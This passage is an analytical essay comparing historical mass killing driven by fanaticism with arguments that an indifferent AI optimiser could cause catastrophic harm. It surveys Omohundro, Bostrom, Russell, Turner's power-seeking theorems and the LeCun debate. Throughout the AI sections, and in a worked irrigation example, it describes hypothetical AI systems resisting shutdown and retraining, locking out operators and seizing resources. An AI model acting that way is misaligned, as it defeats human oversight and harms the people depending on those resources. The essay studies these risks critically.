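Adding the Great Leap and the Indian famines to the 253 million deaths would reduce the share from intentional killing by fanatics to about 56%. If the Great Leap deaths also counted as fanatical because Mao's ideology produced them, the share attributed to fanatics would be about two-thirds. Ideology remains prominent in either case, but intention would be less so, because the total would include 55 to 60 million people whom nobody had set out to kill.

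A list that isn't limited to intentional harm looks very different. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 17 events that killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade. Eight were famines, five were wars and four were epidemics. People may have caused some of the famines, but most of the 17 events were not wars.

Althaus and his co-authors give an argument for the filter that does not depend on the historical totals. In any century, most people die of disease, hunger, accidents or old age, and their deaths are almost no evidence of what anybody wanted. Intentional killings are better evidence of the killers' terminal goals, which are a good guide to what the killers would do with more power. This is partly why the law treats murder as worse than manslaughter. Technology also keeps removing natural and accidental harm, and deaths from infectious disease and starvation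 have fallen dramatically since 1800. If this continues, a civilisation will eventually control its surroundings so fully that what happens will depend mostly on what its most powerful members want. Intentional harm, a small part of past suffering, would then plausibly become the largest part of future suffering.

People intend means as well as ends. An intentional killing therefore shows that the killer accepted the death, but it takes further evidence to establish that the death was a terminal goal, wanted for its own sake. Leopold's forces cut off the hands of Congolese workers deliberately, but as a punishment in a system that existed to make money. They were willing to be cruel for profit, and the cruelty might have ended if buyers had found a cheaper source of rubber.

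The claim that technology removes unintended harm is also doubtful. A critic of *Two sources of human misalignment* pointed to factory farming, which made meat cheaper by treating animals worse. Technology greatly increased the number of hens that suffer, though no farmer needs to want that suffering. The reply was that technology indeed doesn't make people more moral, but that selfish people who cause suffering as a side effect can be bargained with, because they would accept a slightly less efficient method in return for some compensation. Someone who wants the suffering itself has much less reason to accept such an offer.

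This is a good reply when the people causing the harm can notice it and control what they have built. It doesn't help when a powerful system causes harm that its owners don't want and don't know how to stop. The irrigation program gives no weight to the town's thirst, and no payment would change that, since the program has no use for money. A civilisation with excellent technology could still face this problem if powerful systems turned out to be easier to build than to control.

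Terminal goals would matter a great deal in such a world, because the valley dries out as a result of the program's terminal goal, which is a large harvest. The paper's premise that goals will increasingly determine what happens may well be true, but it does not follow that the goals to fear are the ones that include hurting people. The argument better supports the claim that harm is more severe when an agent wants it. An agent that wants suffering will look for ways to produce more of it, while an indifferent agent produces only as much as its goal requires. This is also why, according to the paper, the very worst futures may come from fanatics with obedient AI rather than from AI that disobeys.

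### Greed, power and respectable governments

The atrocities in Leopold's Congo were deliberate, but the authors attribute them primarily to greed, and they attribute the First World War primarily to competition between states. They add that colonial racism and fervent nationalism, which they regard as forms of fanaticism, played some part in each. That is true, but relying on it too heavily would make their thesis impossible to test, because some contempt for outsiders accompanies almost every large killing.

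The starting date also favors the thesis. The list omits the Atlantic slave trade and the Arab and Islamic slave trade, which each killed more than 15 million people, because most of the deaths came before 1800. Slave traders were seeking profit, so a list that began earlier would include many more deaths caused by that motive.

One reader of the fanaticism essay raised the Mongol conquests as another case from before 1800. He argued that the Mongols wanted an empire and did not think their enemies evil, so abolishing fanaticism would have stopped Hitler but not Genghis Khan. In his view, ideology is often added to a conflict that would have happened without it, and the real danger is that one side becomes much stronger than the other. The authors replied that Genghis Khan may have believed heaven had granted him the right to rule the world. They also argued that a great imbalance of power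 can be peaceful if the dominant side has decent values, as they think American dominance mostly was between 1990 and 2015. The first reply is rather weak because the early Mongol Empire was religiously tolerant. The second is stronger, although it depends on the dominant side keeping its values.

The political scientist R. J. Rummel also considered power the main cause. In *Death by Government* (1994), in a passage quoted in *The 20th century's Bloodiest "Megamurderers" according to Prof. R.J. Rummel*, he argued that the more other institutions check a government's power, the less it kills. The figures in the fanaticism essay fit his theory almost as well as they fit the essay's own. Totalitarian regimes caused 153 million of the 253 million deaths, or 60%, and democracies caused less than 3%. Almost 80% of the deaths that the essay attributes to fanatics happened under totalitarian rule.

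Althaus and his co-authors answer that the ideas came first. Hitler, Lenin and Mao were probably fanatics years before they ruled anything, and they built totalitarian states because their plans required them. This convincingly explains where those states came from, but power still matters, because most fanatics without it are nearly as harmless as Benn's paralysed man. Althaus and his co-authors themselves estimate that between 500 million and a billion people alive today hold fanatical views, and almost all of these people will never kill anyone.

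Democracies' small share of the deaths counts in their favour, but it depends on how the deaths are counted. Parliamentary Britain governed India during many of the famines excluded from the count. The United States government encouraged and assisted the Indonesian army in 1965 and 1966, while soldiers and militias killed at least half a million suspected communists. A defender of the thesis can say that the anti-communism of those years was also fanatical, with its own certainty, evil enemy and excuses for murder. That is probably true of many of the killers, but it is a weaker description of officials in Washington who thought they were protecting their country's security and who lived in a country with a free press and regular elections.

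### What moved the killers

National totals explain little about why an individual kills. Arendt thought Eichmann acted from thoughtlessness. She was probably wrong about him, but historians have since studied less famous killers. The best-known study is Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), about Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 men, many of them middle-aged, working-class men from Hamburg. In July 1942 the battalion received orders to round up the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, and shoot all but the men fit for labour. Its commander, who wept over the order, offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. The rest shot around 1,500 people that day, although some slipped away or asked to stop once the killing began. By the end of 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and put another 45,000 on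 trains to the Treblinka death camp.

Browning concluded that most of the men took part in the killing because they did not want to look weak or leave it to their comrades, because they deferred to authority, and because it became easier with practice. He gave antisemitic indoctrination a smaller role.

Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that German culture had long contained an antisemitism aimed at eliminating the Jews, and that the men killed because they thought it was right. As evidence, he cited cruelty that nobody had ordered, the photographs the men took as souvenirs, and how few accepted the chance to opt out.

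Browning and Goldhagen both relied largely on interrogations that West German prosecutors conducted in the 1960s and early 1970s. Under German law, racial hatred was one of the base motives that could make a killing murder, so the former policemen had a strong reason to deny it, and Goldhagen was right to distrust their denials. But his explanation does not easily account for killers who did not grow up in German culture, including the many eastern European auxiliaries who shot Jews for the Nazis. Browning also noted that the battalion contained a few men from Luxembourg, and the limited evidence suggests they behaved much like the Germans.

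The two books disagree more about the low-ranking killers than about the Holocaust as a whole. Browning never doubted that committed antisemites planned the killing and gave the orders. If he is right, an ideology can cause mass killing even when the killers believe in it only weakly, as long as enough of their leaders are committed to it.

Jonathan Leader Maynard develops a similar idea in *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022). He thinks the ideas that make mass killing possible are usually radical versions of ordinary arguments about security, not the utopian dreams and extraordinary hatreds that scholars have focused on. These arguments present the victims as threatening or guilty, or their deaths as a military necessity. Some perpetrators believe the arguments, while others go along with them or use them to get ahead. His cases include Stalin's repression, the Rwandan genocide and the Allied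 bombing of German and Japanese cities. Fanaticism does not easily explain the bombing, because democracies carried it out.

The psychologist Roy Baumeister made the broadest attack on malice as an explanation. In *Evil* (1997), he described a "myth of pure evil", in which wicked outsiders hurt innocent people for pleasure. He argued that most real perpetrators want money or power, are avenging an insult to their pride, or believe that a noble end requires violence, and that only a small minority are sadists. His evidence therefore counts against malice as the usual cause of violence, but it supports idealism as one of the main causes. This puts him much closer to the fanaticism essay than his talk of a myth might suggest. He also observed that victims typically lose far more than perpetrators gain. A robber may kill for a few dollars, so judging his hatred by the size of the victim's loss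 would greatly overstate it.

Hatred may not depend on dehumanising its victims, although a common theory holds that killers must first stop seeing their victims as human. In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (2017), Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham tested this theory in five experiments. People who thought victims had less capacity to think and feel were more willing to support harming them for practical benefit, as in sweatshop labour or animal experiments, but no more willing to support harm they saw as righteous, such as the execution of criminals. Dehumanising descriptions of a stranger likewise made participants more willing to hurt him for money, but no more willing to hurt him for behaving immorally.

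The paper's explanation is that people who want to punish someone need him to understand and feel the punishment. On this account, dehumanisation would have been more useful to Leopold's agents than to Mao's Red Guards, who made their victims confess in front of a crowd. The participants answered questions and imagined scenarios, so the result may not apply to real violence. But if it does, the absence of dehumanising talk is poor evidence that a movement is safe.

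### A cause that harm can do without

A list of intentional killings cannot establish that harm requires intention, because the authors excluded unintended deaths. By their own estimate, the Great Leap famine and the famines in British India killed 55 to 60 million people whose deaths nobody intended. Intentional killing on a vast scale doesn't require hatred or fanaticism either. Neither drove the killing in Leopold's Congo, which is among the ten worst atrocities. Althaus and Baumann accept the general point, and write that incompetence, irrationality, indifference and failures of coordination cause many of the world's biggest problems.

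The evidence that fanaticism makes mass killing more likely is much better, though a list of atrocities is an incomplete measure because it omits fanatical governments that killed few people and ordinary governments that killed none. At its peak, communism governed somewhat more than a third of humanity, and most of the world's people have spent little of the time since 1800 under fascist or theocratic governments. Fanatics nevertheless account for 69% of the deaths in the larger events, which on this rough comparison is far more than their share of government would suggest. North and South Korea offer a closer comparison, since they were one country until the middle of the twentieth century. Nearly half of North Koreans are now malnourished, while South Koreans are more than twenty times wealthier. The two countries also differ in their institutions and allies, so ideology can't explain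 the whole difference.

Fanaticism probably also makes killing more severe, because a fanatic's aims can require the death or submission of millions and leave little room for a settlement. A government that preaches extermination and commands an army is therefore one of the clearest warning signs of mass death. The absence of such preaching is much weaker evidence of safety, since King Leopold II's pursuit of rubber caused mass death in the Congo even though extermination was not his aim.

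## The view that pursuing an indifferent goal is enough

Several mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that a machine could do harm on the largest scale without feeling anything, believing in any cause, or having even a familiar human motive like the greed of King Leopold II's agents in the Congo. In their view, it would be enough for the machine to pursue an indifferent goal very capably. A goal is indifferent in this sense if what happens to people makes no difference to how well an outcome scores.

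### From Wiener to Yudkowsky and Soares

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he noted that some programs could play checkers better than their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He worried that machines would act faster than people could understand what was happening. For example, the owner of an automatic bottle factory set to maximize production may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival if the scoring rules did not match what the nation wanted. Wiener advised people to check, before starting such a machine, that they had given it the goal they wanted and not "a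 colorful imitation of it".

The owner of Wiener's factory can switch it off once he understands the problem. Omohundro (2008), a computer scientist, added a reason why a machine might resist being switched off. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. If somebody unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so a robot that chooses actions by their expected number of wins will act to stay plugged in. It will also try to get money and computing power, since both help it win. In a talk on the paper, which Omohundro (2009) published as *AGI-08 Talk*, he compared the robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess. The comparison is slightly misleading, because a sociopath has desires and feelings of his own, while everything the robot does follows from its goal of winning chess games.

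Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes the worst case for a chess-playing robot. If the robot predicts that an engineer will keep trying to unplug it, its best plan may be to kill him, because its chess goal puts no negative weight on murder. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", which a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. He thought designers could counteract them by including other people's interests in the goal, and that societies would need laws and enforcement for machines as they do for people.

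Yudkowsky (2008), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summed up the argument in a sentence that people still quote. The AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but it can use your atoms for something else. This added the idea that people are themselves a resource, as well as rivals for other resources. He also considered a system much more capable than a chess robot, one that could build machines atom by atom. It would not need robot armies or blackmail, and could rearrange the matter of the solar system before anyone had worked out how to respond. Years later he made the same point in economic terms, in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes and answers. To a machine that maximises paperclips, leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost, the paperclips it could have made from that person. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice.

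In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned these ideas into two general theses. He first defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine could have a great deal of this skill and use all of it to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. If the thesis is right, a machine won't necessarily become kinder as it becomes more intelligent.

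Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same intermediate goals, because these improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He listed survival, keeping one's final goal unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even an agent that doesn't value its own life has reason to protect it if its goal extends into the future and it can advance that goal by surviving. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He pointed out that most people have good reason to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

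A modest final goal may not limit a machine to a modest use of resources. Bostrom's example is a system that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again, because each check slightly raises the probability of success. This assumes that using the extra resources sacrifices nothing that matters to its goal. Bostrom wrote that acquiring more resources may often not be worthwhile for a system that has weak technology or competes with others of similar power.

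Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrated the danger with an ordinary request in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In the passage, which Thorstad (2026) quotes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because this is the fastest way to test millions of possible drugs. Russell has also argued more generally that if an objective depends on only some of the things a system can change, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about some of those.

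*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records an exchange from the same year in which Russell gave an even simpler case. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person nearby will switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Pressing the button is then part of the best plan for fetching the coffee. Russell stressed that the model contained "No hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions" and no survival instinct. As a remedy, he proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want.

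In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online supplement, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, includes a parable that Soares wrote in 2023. Engineers give increasing computing power to a system that they trained only to predict text. The system, which has no feelings, becomes superintelligent, burns every human for fuel and fills galaxies with strange puppet shows that happen to satisfy drives it acquired in training. Unlike Wiener's factory owner, who chose the wrong purpose, the engineers did not choose the goal their system pursues. If training can produce goals in this way, wording the request more carefully would not be enough. The parable illustrates that possibility but is not evidence of how likely it is.

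### The argument in steps

Together, these writers' contributions make an argument with five steps.

1. A system selects its actions by how well they score on an objective, and the objective gives no weight to something that people need.
2. The system and the people draw on the same limited resources, such as water, energy or land.
3. More of these resources would raise the score, and the system is capable enough to take them.
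4. The people who lose out try to take the resources back, change the objective or switch the system off, and any of these would lower the score.
5. The objective therefore gives the system a reason to stop them, and it will do so if it can and if the cost is low enough.

The first three steps are enough for people to be harmed. The last two explain why the harm might continue after people notice it, as harm from an enemy or a fanatic does. Any step can fail in a particular case. For example, a chess program on a phone gives no weight to human life, but the only resource it can use up is the phone's battery.

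### The irrigation program in numbers

The program that dries out a town to increase the harvest follows these steps, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose it has 100 units of water to allocate, and each unit that goes to the crops adds 1 to its score. The town needs 20 units, and the designers can choose how much each of those units adds to the score. Any water beyond that is useless to the town and adds nothing if sent there.

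| Weight on each unit the town needs | Score if the crops get all 100 | Score if the town gets 20 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | Town gets nothing |
| 0.5 | 100 | 90 | Town gets nothing |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | A tie |
| 2 | 100 | 120 | Town gets 20 |

The program sends the town no water if the town's weight is zero, and everything it needs if the weight is above 1. A weight of 0.5 represents some concern for the town, but the town still gets no water because every unit is worth more in the fields.

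Now suppose the weight is 0 and a human operator may notice the problem. With probability p, he will override the gates and restore the town's 20 units. If the program does nothing to stop him, its expected score is 100 − 20p. It could also prevent the override, perhaps by locking him out of the control system. This would lower its score by 3 units but guarantee it 97. Prevention scores higher when p is greater than 0.15, so the program would then interfere with the operator.

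The threshold is the number of points the program gives up for prevention divided by the number it stands to lose. If the operator were going to shut the system down and leave the crops without water, the possible loss would be 100 points and the threshold would fall to 0.03. In Russell's coffee example, disabling the button sacrifices nothing, so any chance of interference is enough. Concern for the town raises the threshold. At a weight of 0.5, the program would lose only 10 points to an override instead of 20, so prevention would be worthwhile only if p were above 0.30.

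This calculation has no term for anger or fear. Somebody watching the gates might think the program was jealously guarding its water or had taken a dislike to the operator. Either description might help the observer predict what the program would do next, but would be misleading about how to change its behaviour. Trying to calm the program down or apologising to it would achieve nothing, but changing the weight to 2 would end the conflict.

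Russell's remedy can be applied to the same example. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him, explains that a machine built on his principles would try to achieve what people want, while being unsure what that is and learning about it from their behaviour. Suppose the program calculates a 20% chance that the right weight on the town's water is 3 and an 80% chance that it is 0. The average weight is 0.6, so it starts by sending all the water to the crops. But if the operator knows the right weight and steps in only when it is 3, his override raises the true score from 100 to 140. Leaving him free to act gives an expected score of 108, against 97 for locking him out. Letting him interfere now gives the program a higher expected score, but only because he knows more than it does about the right weight and acts on that knowledge.

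### What remains of intention

The town's thirst is a side effect of the program's plan, because the harvest would be just as large if the town found water elsewhere. Blocking the operator, however, is an intended means, because the plan to lock him out works only if he fails to open the gates, and the program selects it for that reason.

This is a weak kind of intention. People who intend to do something usually commit to it and don't keep reconsidering. The program might recalculate everything each morning without storing yesterday's decision. But as long as the numbers stay the same, it will lock the operator out again, which will look like determination to him. A philosopher who thinks intention requires a mind can deny that the program has any and still make the same prediction about the gates.

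On this view, harm doesn't require malice, emotion or ideology, but it does require something that selects actions for their effects. This distinguishes it from the view that accidents and ordinary incentives can produce disasters even when no person or machine aims at anything like them. *Is the worry that AI will become malevolent or conscious?*, an explanation from the website AISafety.info, likewise treats consciousness as unnecessary for harm. An AI's inner experience might matter morally, but the danger would come from its planning and competence.

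### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The irrigation example starts from one objective. A more ambitious claim is that resistance and acquisition would be the best policy for most objectives, including ones nobody has thought of yet. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved the first formal results of this kind.

Their theorems concern Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states. In each state an agent chooses an action, which leads to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. The discount rate, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. The closer it is to 1, the more patient the agent is.

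Turner and his co-authors define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s, the formula is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the most reward an agent starting from s can collect, R(s) is the reward for s, and the average is over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in that state and can't change that reward. The factor at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

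To illustrate the definition, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave, so the agent's power there is the average of one random number, which is 1/2. In another state, the agent can either stay forever or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. It will pick whichever has the higher reward, so its power is the average of the larger of two random numbers, which is 2/3. The extra option raises the agent's reward on average, even if the agent does not value freedom.

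The claim about "most" goals is based on taking any reward function and shuffling which states receive which rewards. For example, a corridor might have a room at each end, with the room on the right offering copies of all the options on the left and one more. Whenever a reward function makes it better to go left, swapping the rewards of matching states gives another function that makes it better to go right. Going left can therefore be strictly better in at most half of the shuffles.

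The same method works for shutdown when an agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited time. In the main example, the agent can stay for ever in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. The proof shows that at least half of the shuffles make it optimal to avoid shutdown. A follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised this to at least three-quarters. In larger worlds the proportion can be much higher. The follow-up suggests that if Pac-Man's normal scoring were replaced with rewards for the game's states, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal to die immediately.

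These results are a good answer to the objection that people who expect machines to resist shutdown are merely projecting human instincts onto them. In the model, the agent avoids shutdown because of how the world is laid out and because it has something to maximise. But the theorems rest on demanding assumptions, namely that the world is finite, that the agent can always tell which state it is in, and that its policy is perfectly optimal, which real systems' policies rarely are. They also require certain symmetries between the options, which irregular randomness can break.

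Counting shuffles also does not show how probable each one is, because the count weights them all equally and, as Turner and his co-authors acknowledge, designers do not assign rewards at random. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, on his website TurnTrout, Turner says the researchers who argued about Russell's coffee robot should have been debating how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, given a particular environment and their beliefs about the agent's objective. He has since added a warning to another TurnTrout post that treating reward functions as specifying an AI's goals is a misconception. Rewards change a system during training, and the goals it ends up with, if any, may differ from what the reward function specifies.

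The theorems do not prove that machines would take resources from people. Turner and his co-authors conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anyone else. Power in their sense can be harmless or even beneficial. For example, a robot crossing a room with a vase in it will tend not to smash the vase straight away, since an intact vase leaves more options open. Thorstad argues that keeping options open is too different from overthrowing humanity for the theorems to connect the two.

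The theorems add little in the case of the irrigation program, because we already know its objective and anyone can do the calculation. They would be more useful to a mayor who knew that a very capable optimiser controlled the gates but did not know its objective. They would give her some reason to test the off switch before she needed it.

### Whether an indifferent system would spare people

A common objection is that an indifferent machine would have no reason to go out of its way to kill anyone. Earth contains a tiny share of the energy and matter in the universe, so a superintelligent system could leave people alone and mine asteroids instead.

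Soares replies that the system would not have to choose between Earth and the asteroids, because it could use both. It would gain energy from the living things on Earth if they held more than it took to extract. He says, from memory and without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the living world gives about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. A quick burst of energy could be valuable to a system trying to reach distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. The system could also harm people without touching them, because the Earth would freeze if it surrounded the sun with machinery to collect the light.

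His other reason is that people are a possible threat, because a civilisation that has built one superintelligence could build another that might compete with the first. In the irrigation example, this means a higher p or a larger loss if the operator succeeds. The same calculation can also make people safer, since a system confident that they could not interfere would have no reason to spend resources on stopping them, though it might still take their water.

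Soares argues that trade would protect humans, as some people hope, only until a machine could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. The number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and many of those that remain are alive because some people are fond of them. He adds that people have not replaced cows because they cannot yet turn the same matter into anything more useful. One reader objected, correctly, that people do take cows apart for their parts. Being useful is therefore little comfort, because a species can remain numerous while its members are treated terribly.

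Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad discusses, gives another reason a machine might spare people. Getting rid of them might close off options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with. This is a reason to doubt that a preference for open options must lead to conquest, but a much weaker one if the system could create whatever agents it needed. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might suspect that other powerful agents exist, or that it is living in a simulation controlled by another superintelligence. Either possibility could give it strategic reasons to behave differently, though he does not claim to know what behavior those reasons would favor.

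The most promising reply is that a machine might care about people a little, and that this might be enough if Earth is such a small part of what it could have. In the irrigation example, whether a little concern is enough seems to depend on how much the last units of water are worth. When every unit was worth 1 to the crops, a weight of 0.5 on the town achieved nothing. If the fields were almost saturated, so that the last 20 units added only 0.1 each, any weight above 0.1 would save the town. A weight of 0 would not save it as long as the crops gained anything from those units.

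Soares thinks that getting a machine to care about people even slightly, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as getting it to care in full. He doesn't defend this claim in detail, and it is less secure than his others. A strictly indifferent system would have no reason of its own to spare anyone, and he is probably right that this would be true even if sparing people took few resources. But a real system might not be strictly indifferent, particularly if it had learned from human writing, which is full of concern for people.

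### People and ant colonies

Writers often compare people to ants to explain indifference quickly. Torres (2017) does this in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, a reply to Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, who thought that an AI would need something like emotions to be a threat. When people build a suburb on land where ants have their colonies, huge numbers of ants die. The builders aren't evil and don't hate ants, but they want houses and are much more powerful than the ants. Torres suggests that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could wipe out humanity in the same way.

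The comparison shows that mass death does not require hostility, but it is less useful for showing that mass death does not require feelings, since builders have feelings and want houses because of them. Torres gives other examples to support the second point. A bulldozer can wreck a city if someone wedges its throttle forward with a shoe, although it would never steer around an obstacle. A heat-seeking missile, an example Torres takes from the researcher Olle Häggström, is closer to the irrigation program because it has no emotions and still corrects its course when the target moves.

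Torres calls the destruction of the colonies a genocide, but housing developers don't threaten ants as a group. They destroy the nests on their own sites and stop when they have enough houses. The comparison illustrates the harm, but human extinction would also require an agent with a goal that more land would always serve, like that of Bostrom's system for making 32 paperclips, and the technology to pursue it everywhere.

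Ants also cannot effectively resist builders, so the analogy has no counterpart to an AI locking out its operator. People could threaten an AI's plans, which gives a capable AI more reason to act against them than a builder has to act against ants. People could also bargain with it, explain what they want, or disconnect it while it was still weak.

The largest difference is that ants did not make human beings and had no say in what human beings want. People build AI systems, decide how to train them and can test them before putting them in charge of anything. If a town's own engineers had designed the irrigation program, they could have put 20 units of drinking water into its objective before connecting it to the gates.

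## The view that machines without drives are not dangerous

The town's engineers chose the irrigation program's goal, and some sceptics think this removes most of the danger. In their view, people fear intelligent machines because they picture rivals with human ambitions, whereas a machine pursues only the goals its designers give it.

### The argument from evolution

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made this case in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In a passage that appears in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, he blames the fear of a robot takeover on a "muzzy conception of intelligence", which treats intelligence as a wish-granting potion that some agents have more of than others. He argues that being clever is different from wanting something, because intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans are both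 clever and aggressive, he says, because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, developed the point a year later in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They compare intelligence to horns or sharp claws, which help an animal survive but do not make it want to rule. Humans descend from often violent primates, for whom intelligence was a route to social dominance, so people assume the two go together. In other intelligent species, they don't always. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than intelligence. They add that AI systems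 never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve even a survival instinct.

Both men expected people to turn AI into weapons and expected it to disrupt much of the economy, but they thought the machines would remain under human command.

The elephants are good evidence that intelligence alone does not make an animal domineering. Bostrom, who expects trouble from intelligent machines, agrees, and his orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. Zador and LeCun expect intelligence to serve whatever goals people set, whereas Bostrom worries about what a very capable machine would do to achieve them. An animal can also do damage without wanting to dominate anyone. Hungry elephants will flatten a rice field whatever their social structure. Hunger is an evolved drive, but the irrigation program has no such drive and still takes the town's water.

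The sceptics, like the researchers who blame hatred and ideology for the worst atrocities, treat motive as the source of danger. The researchers find hatred in dictators and fanatical movements, and expect more killing from people like them. Because the sceptics find no such motive in a machine, they expect it to do nothing of the kind unless a person orders it to. Both groups therefore worry about hostile people with obedient machines. But the sceptics' view depends on a stronger claim, that harm on the scale of those atrocities requires something like hatred or ambition, and the history of atrocities doesn't show that it does.

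### The argument over the coffee robot

LeCun posted the article on Facebook in 2019, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. One commenter objected that an AI whose goal was to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, because a shutdown would end its earnings. Stuart Russell then gave his example of a coffee robot that presses a button to disable a person who might switch it off, and called the point "a simple mathematical observation".

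Given Russell's assumptions, a robot fetching coffee does best by pressing a button that disables a person who might switch it off. Zador objected that killing people is risky for a robot that isn't omnipotent, because other people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. Suppose p is the chance that the person switches the robot off if it leaves him alone, and r is the chance that retaliation stops it if it disables him. The robot gets the coffee with probability 1 − p if it leaves him alone and 1 − r if it disables him, so it presses the button only if r is smaller than p. Russell's example sets r at zero, while Zador thinks it would usually be large. Zador is probably right about a weak robot, but a very capable one might find ways to make r small.

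Zador added that an omnipotent robot would not need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid.

LeCun had five replies. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to stay switched on. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Competent designers would also keep a way to add new terms to the objective if the machine misbehaved. Even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus with no intelligence can kill a person. A second machine, designed only to neutralise the first, would win if it had similar computing resources.

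The virus is an awkward example for a sceptic because it kills people without any wish to dominate them. The argument about finished tasks applies to a robot fetching one cup of coffee, but not to the stock-market machine, whose task never ends. LeCun's strongest reply is that designers can build safeguards into the machine's objective. Suppose the robot gains 1 point for the coffee and loses K points for disabling a person. If nobody retaliates, it presses the button only when the probability p is greater than K, so any penalty above 1 stops it completely. LeCun compared leaving out such a safeguard to building a car without brakes.

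A penalty like this works for harms the designers have thought of. It wouldn't stop the robot from locking the kitchen door so nobody can reach the switch. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such caveats to add each one to an objective.

LeCun himself provided the most useful evidence when he mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this proved his point, because a company had put the wrong objective into a system that connects with billions of people. LeCun thought it unremarkable because, in his view, companies correct bad side effects when they appear. The episode counts against LeCun's suggestion that only stupid people write bad objectives. It also shows that people can replace a bad objective, at least when the software does nothing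 to stop them.

By the end LeCun had accepted that good objectives are hard to design, that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, and that people must therefore be able to update objectives. Zador agreed that aligning machines' values with human ones was an important unsolved problem. Russell conceded less, though he acknowledged that Facebook had reset its objective. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who tried to summarise the two sides, agreed with LeCun that people have much more control over machines than over one another, because they can design and train a machine's objective. He suspected that the remaining disagreement was partly about tolerance for risk, since LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem and Russell would not be.

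LeCun doubted that anyone would accidentally build a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity whose bad objective was "(somehow) un-modifiable". But Russell's argument suggests how that could happen. A robot that scores points only for fetching coffee would score fewer if somebody retrained it to fetch tea, so it has a reason to prevent retraining as well as shutdown. LeCun's plan to correct objectives as problems emerge works only while the machine cooperates or is too weak to resist. Bengio raised a related worry in his last comment, that more powerful systems would make mistakes more harmful and leave less time to react.

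### LeCun and Bengio in 2026

LeCun still expects people to stay in charge. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, he has no doubt that machines will eventually match humans in every domain, but he expects them to work like a staff of research assistants. Even if they are better than people at solving problems, he says, "we will still be their boss". French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun Pushes Back on AGI Hype at India AI Summit* reports that in New Delhi the same year he described AI as a tool that amplifies people. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches humans at most tasks.)

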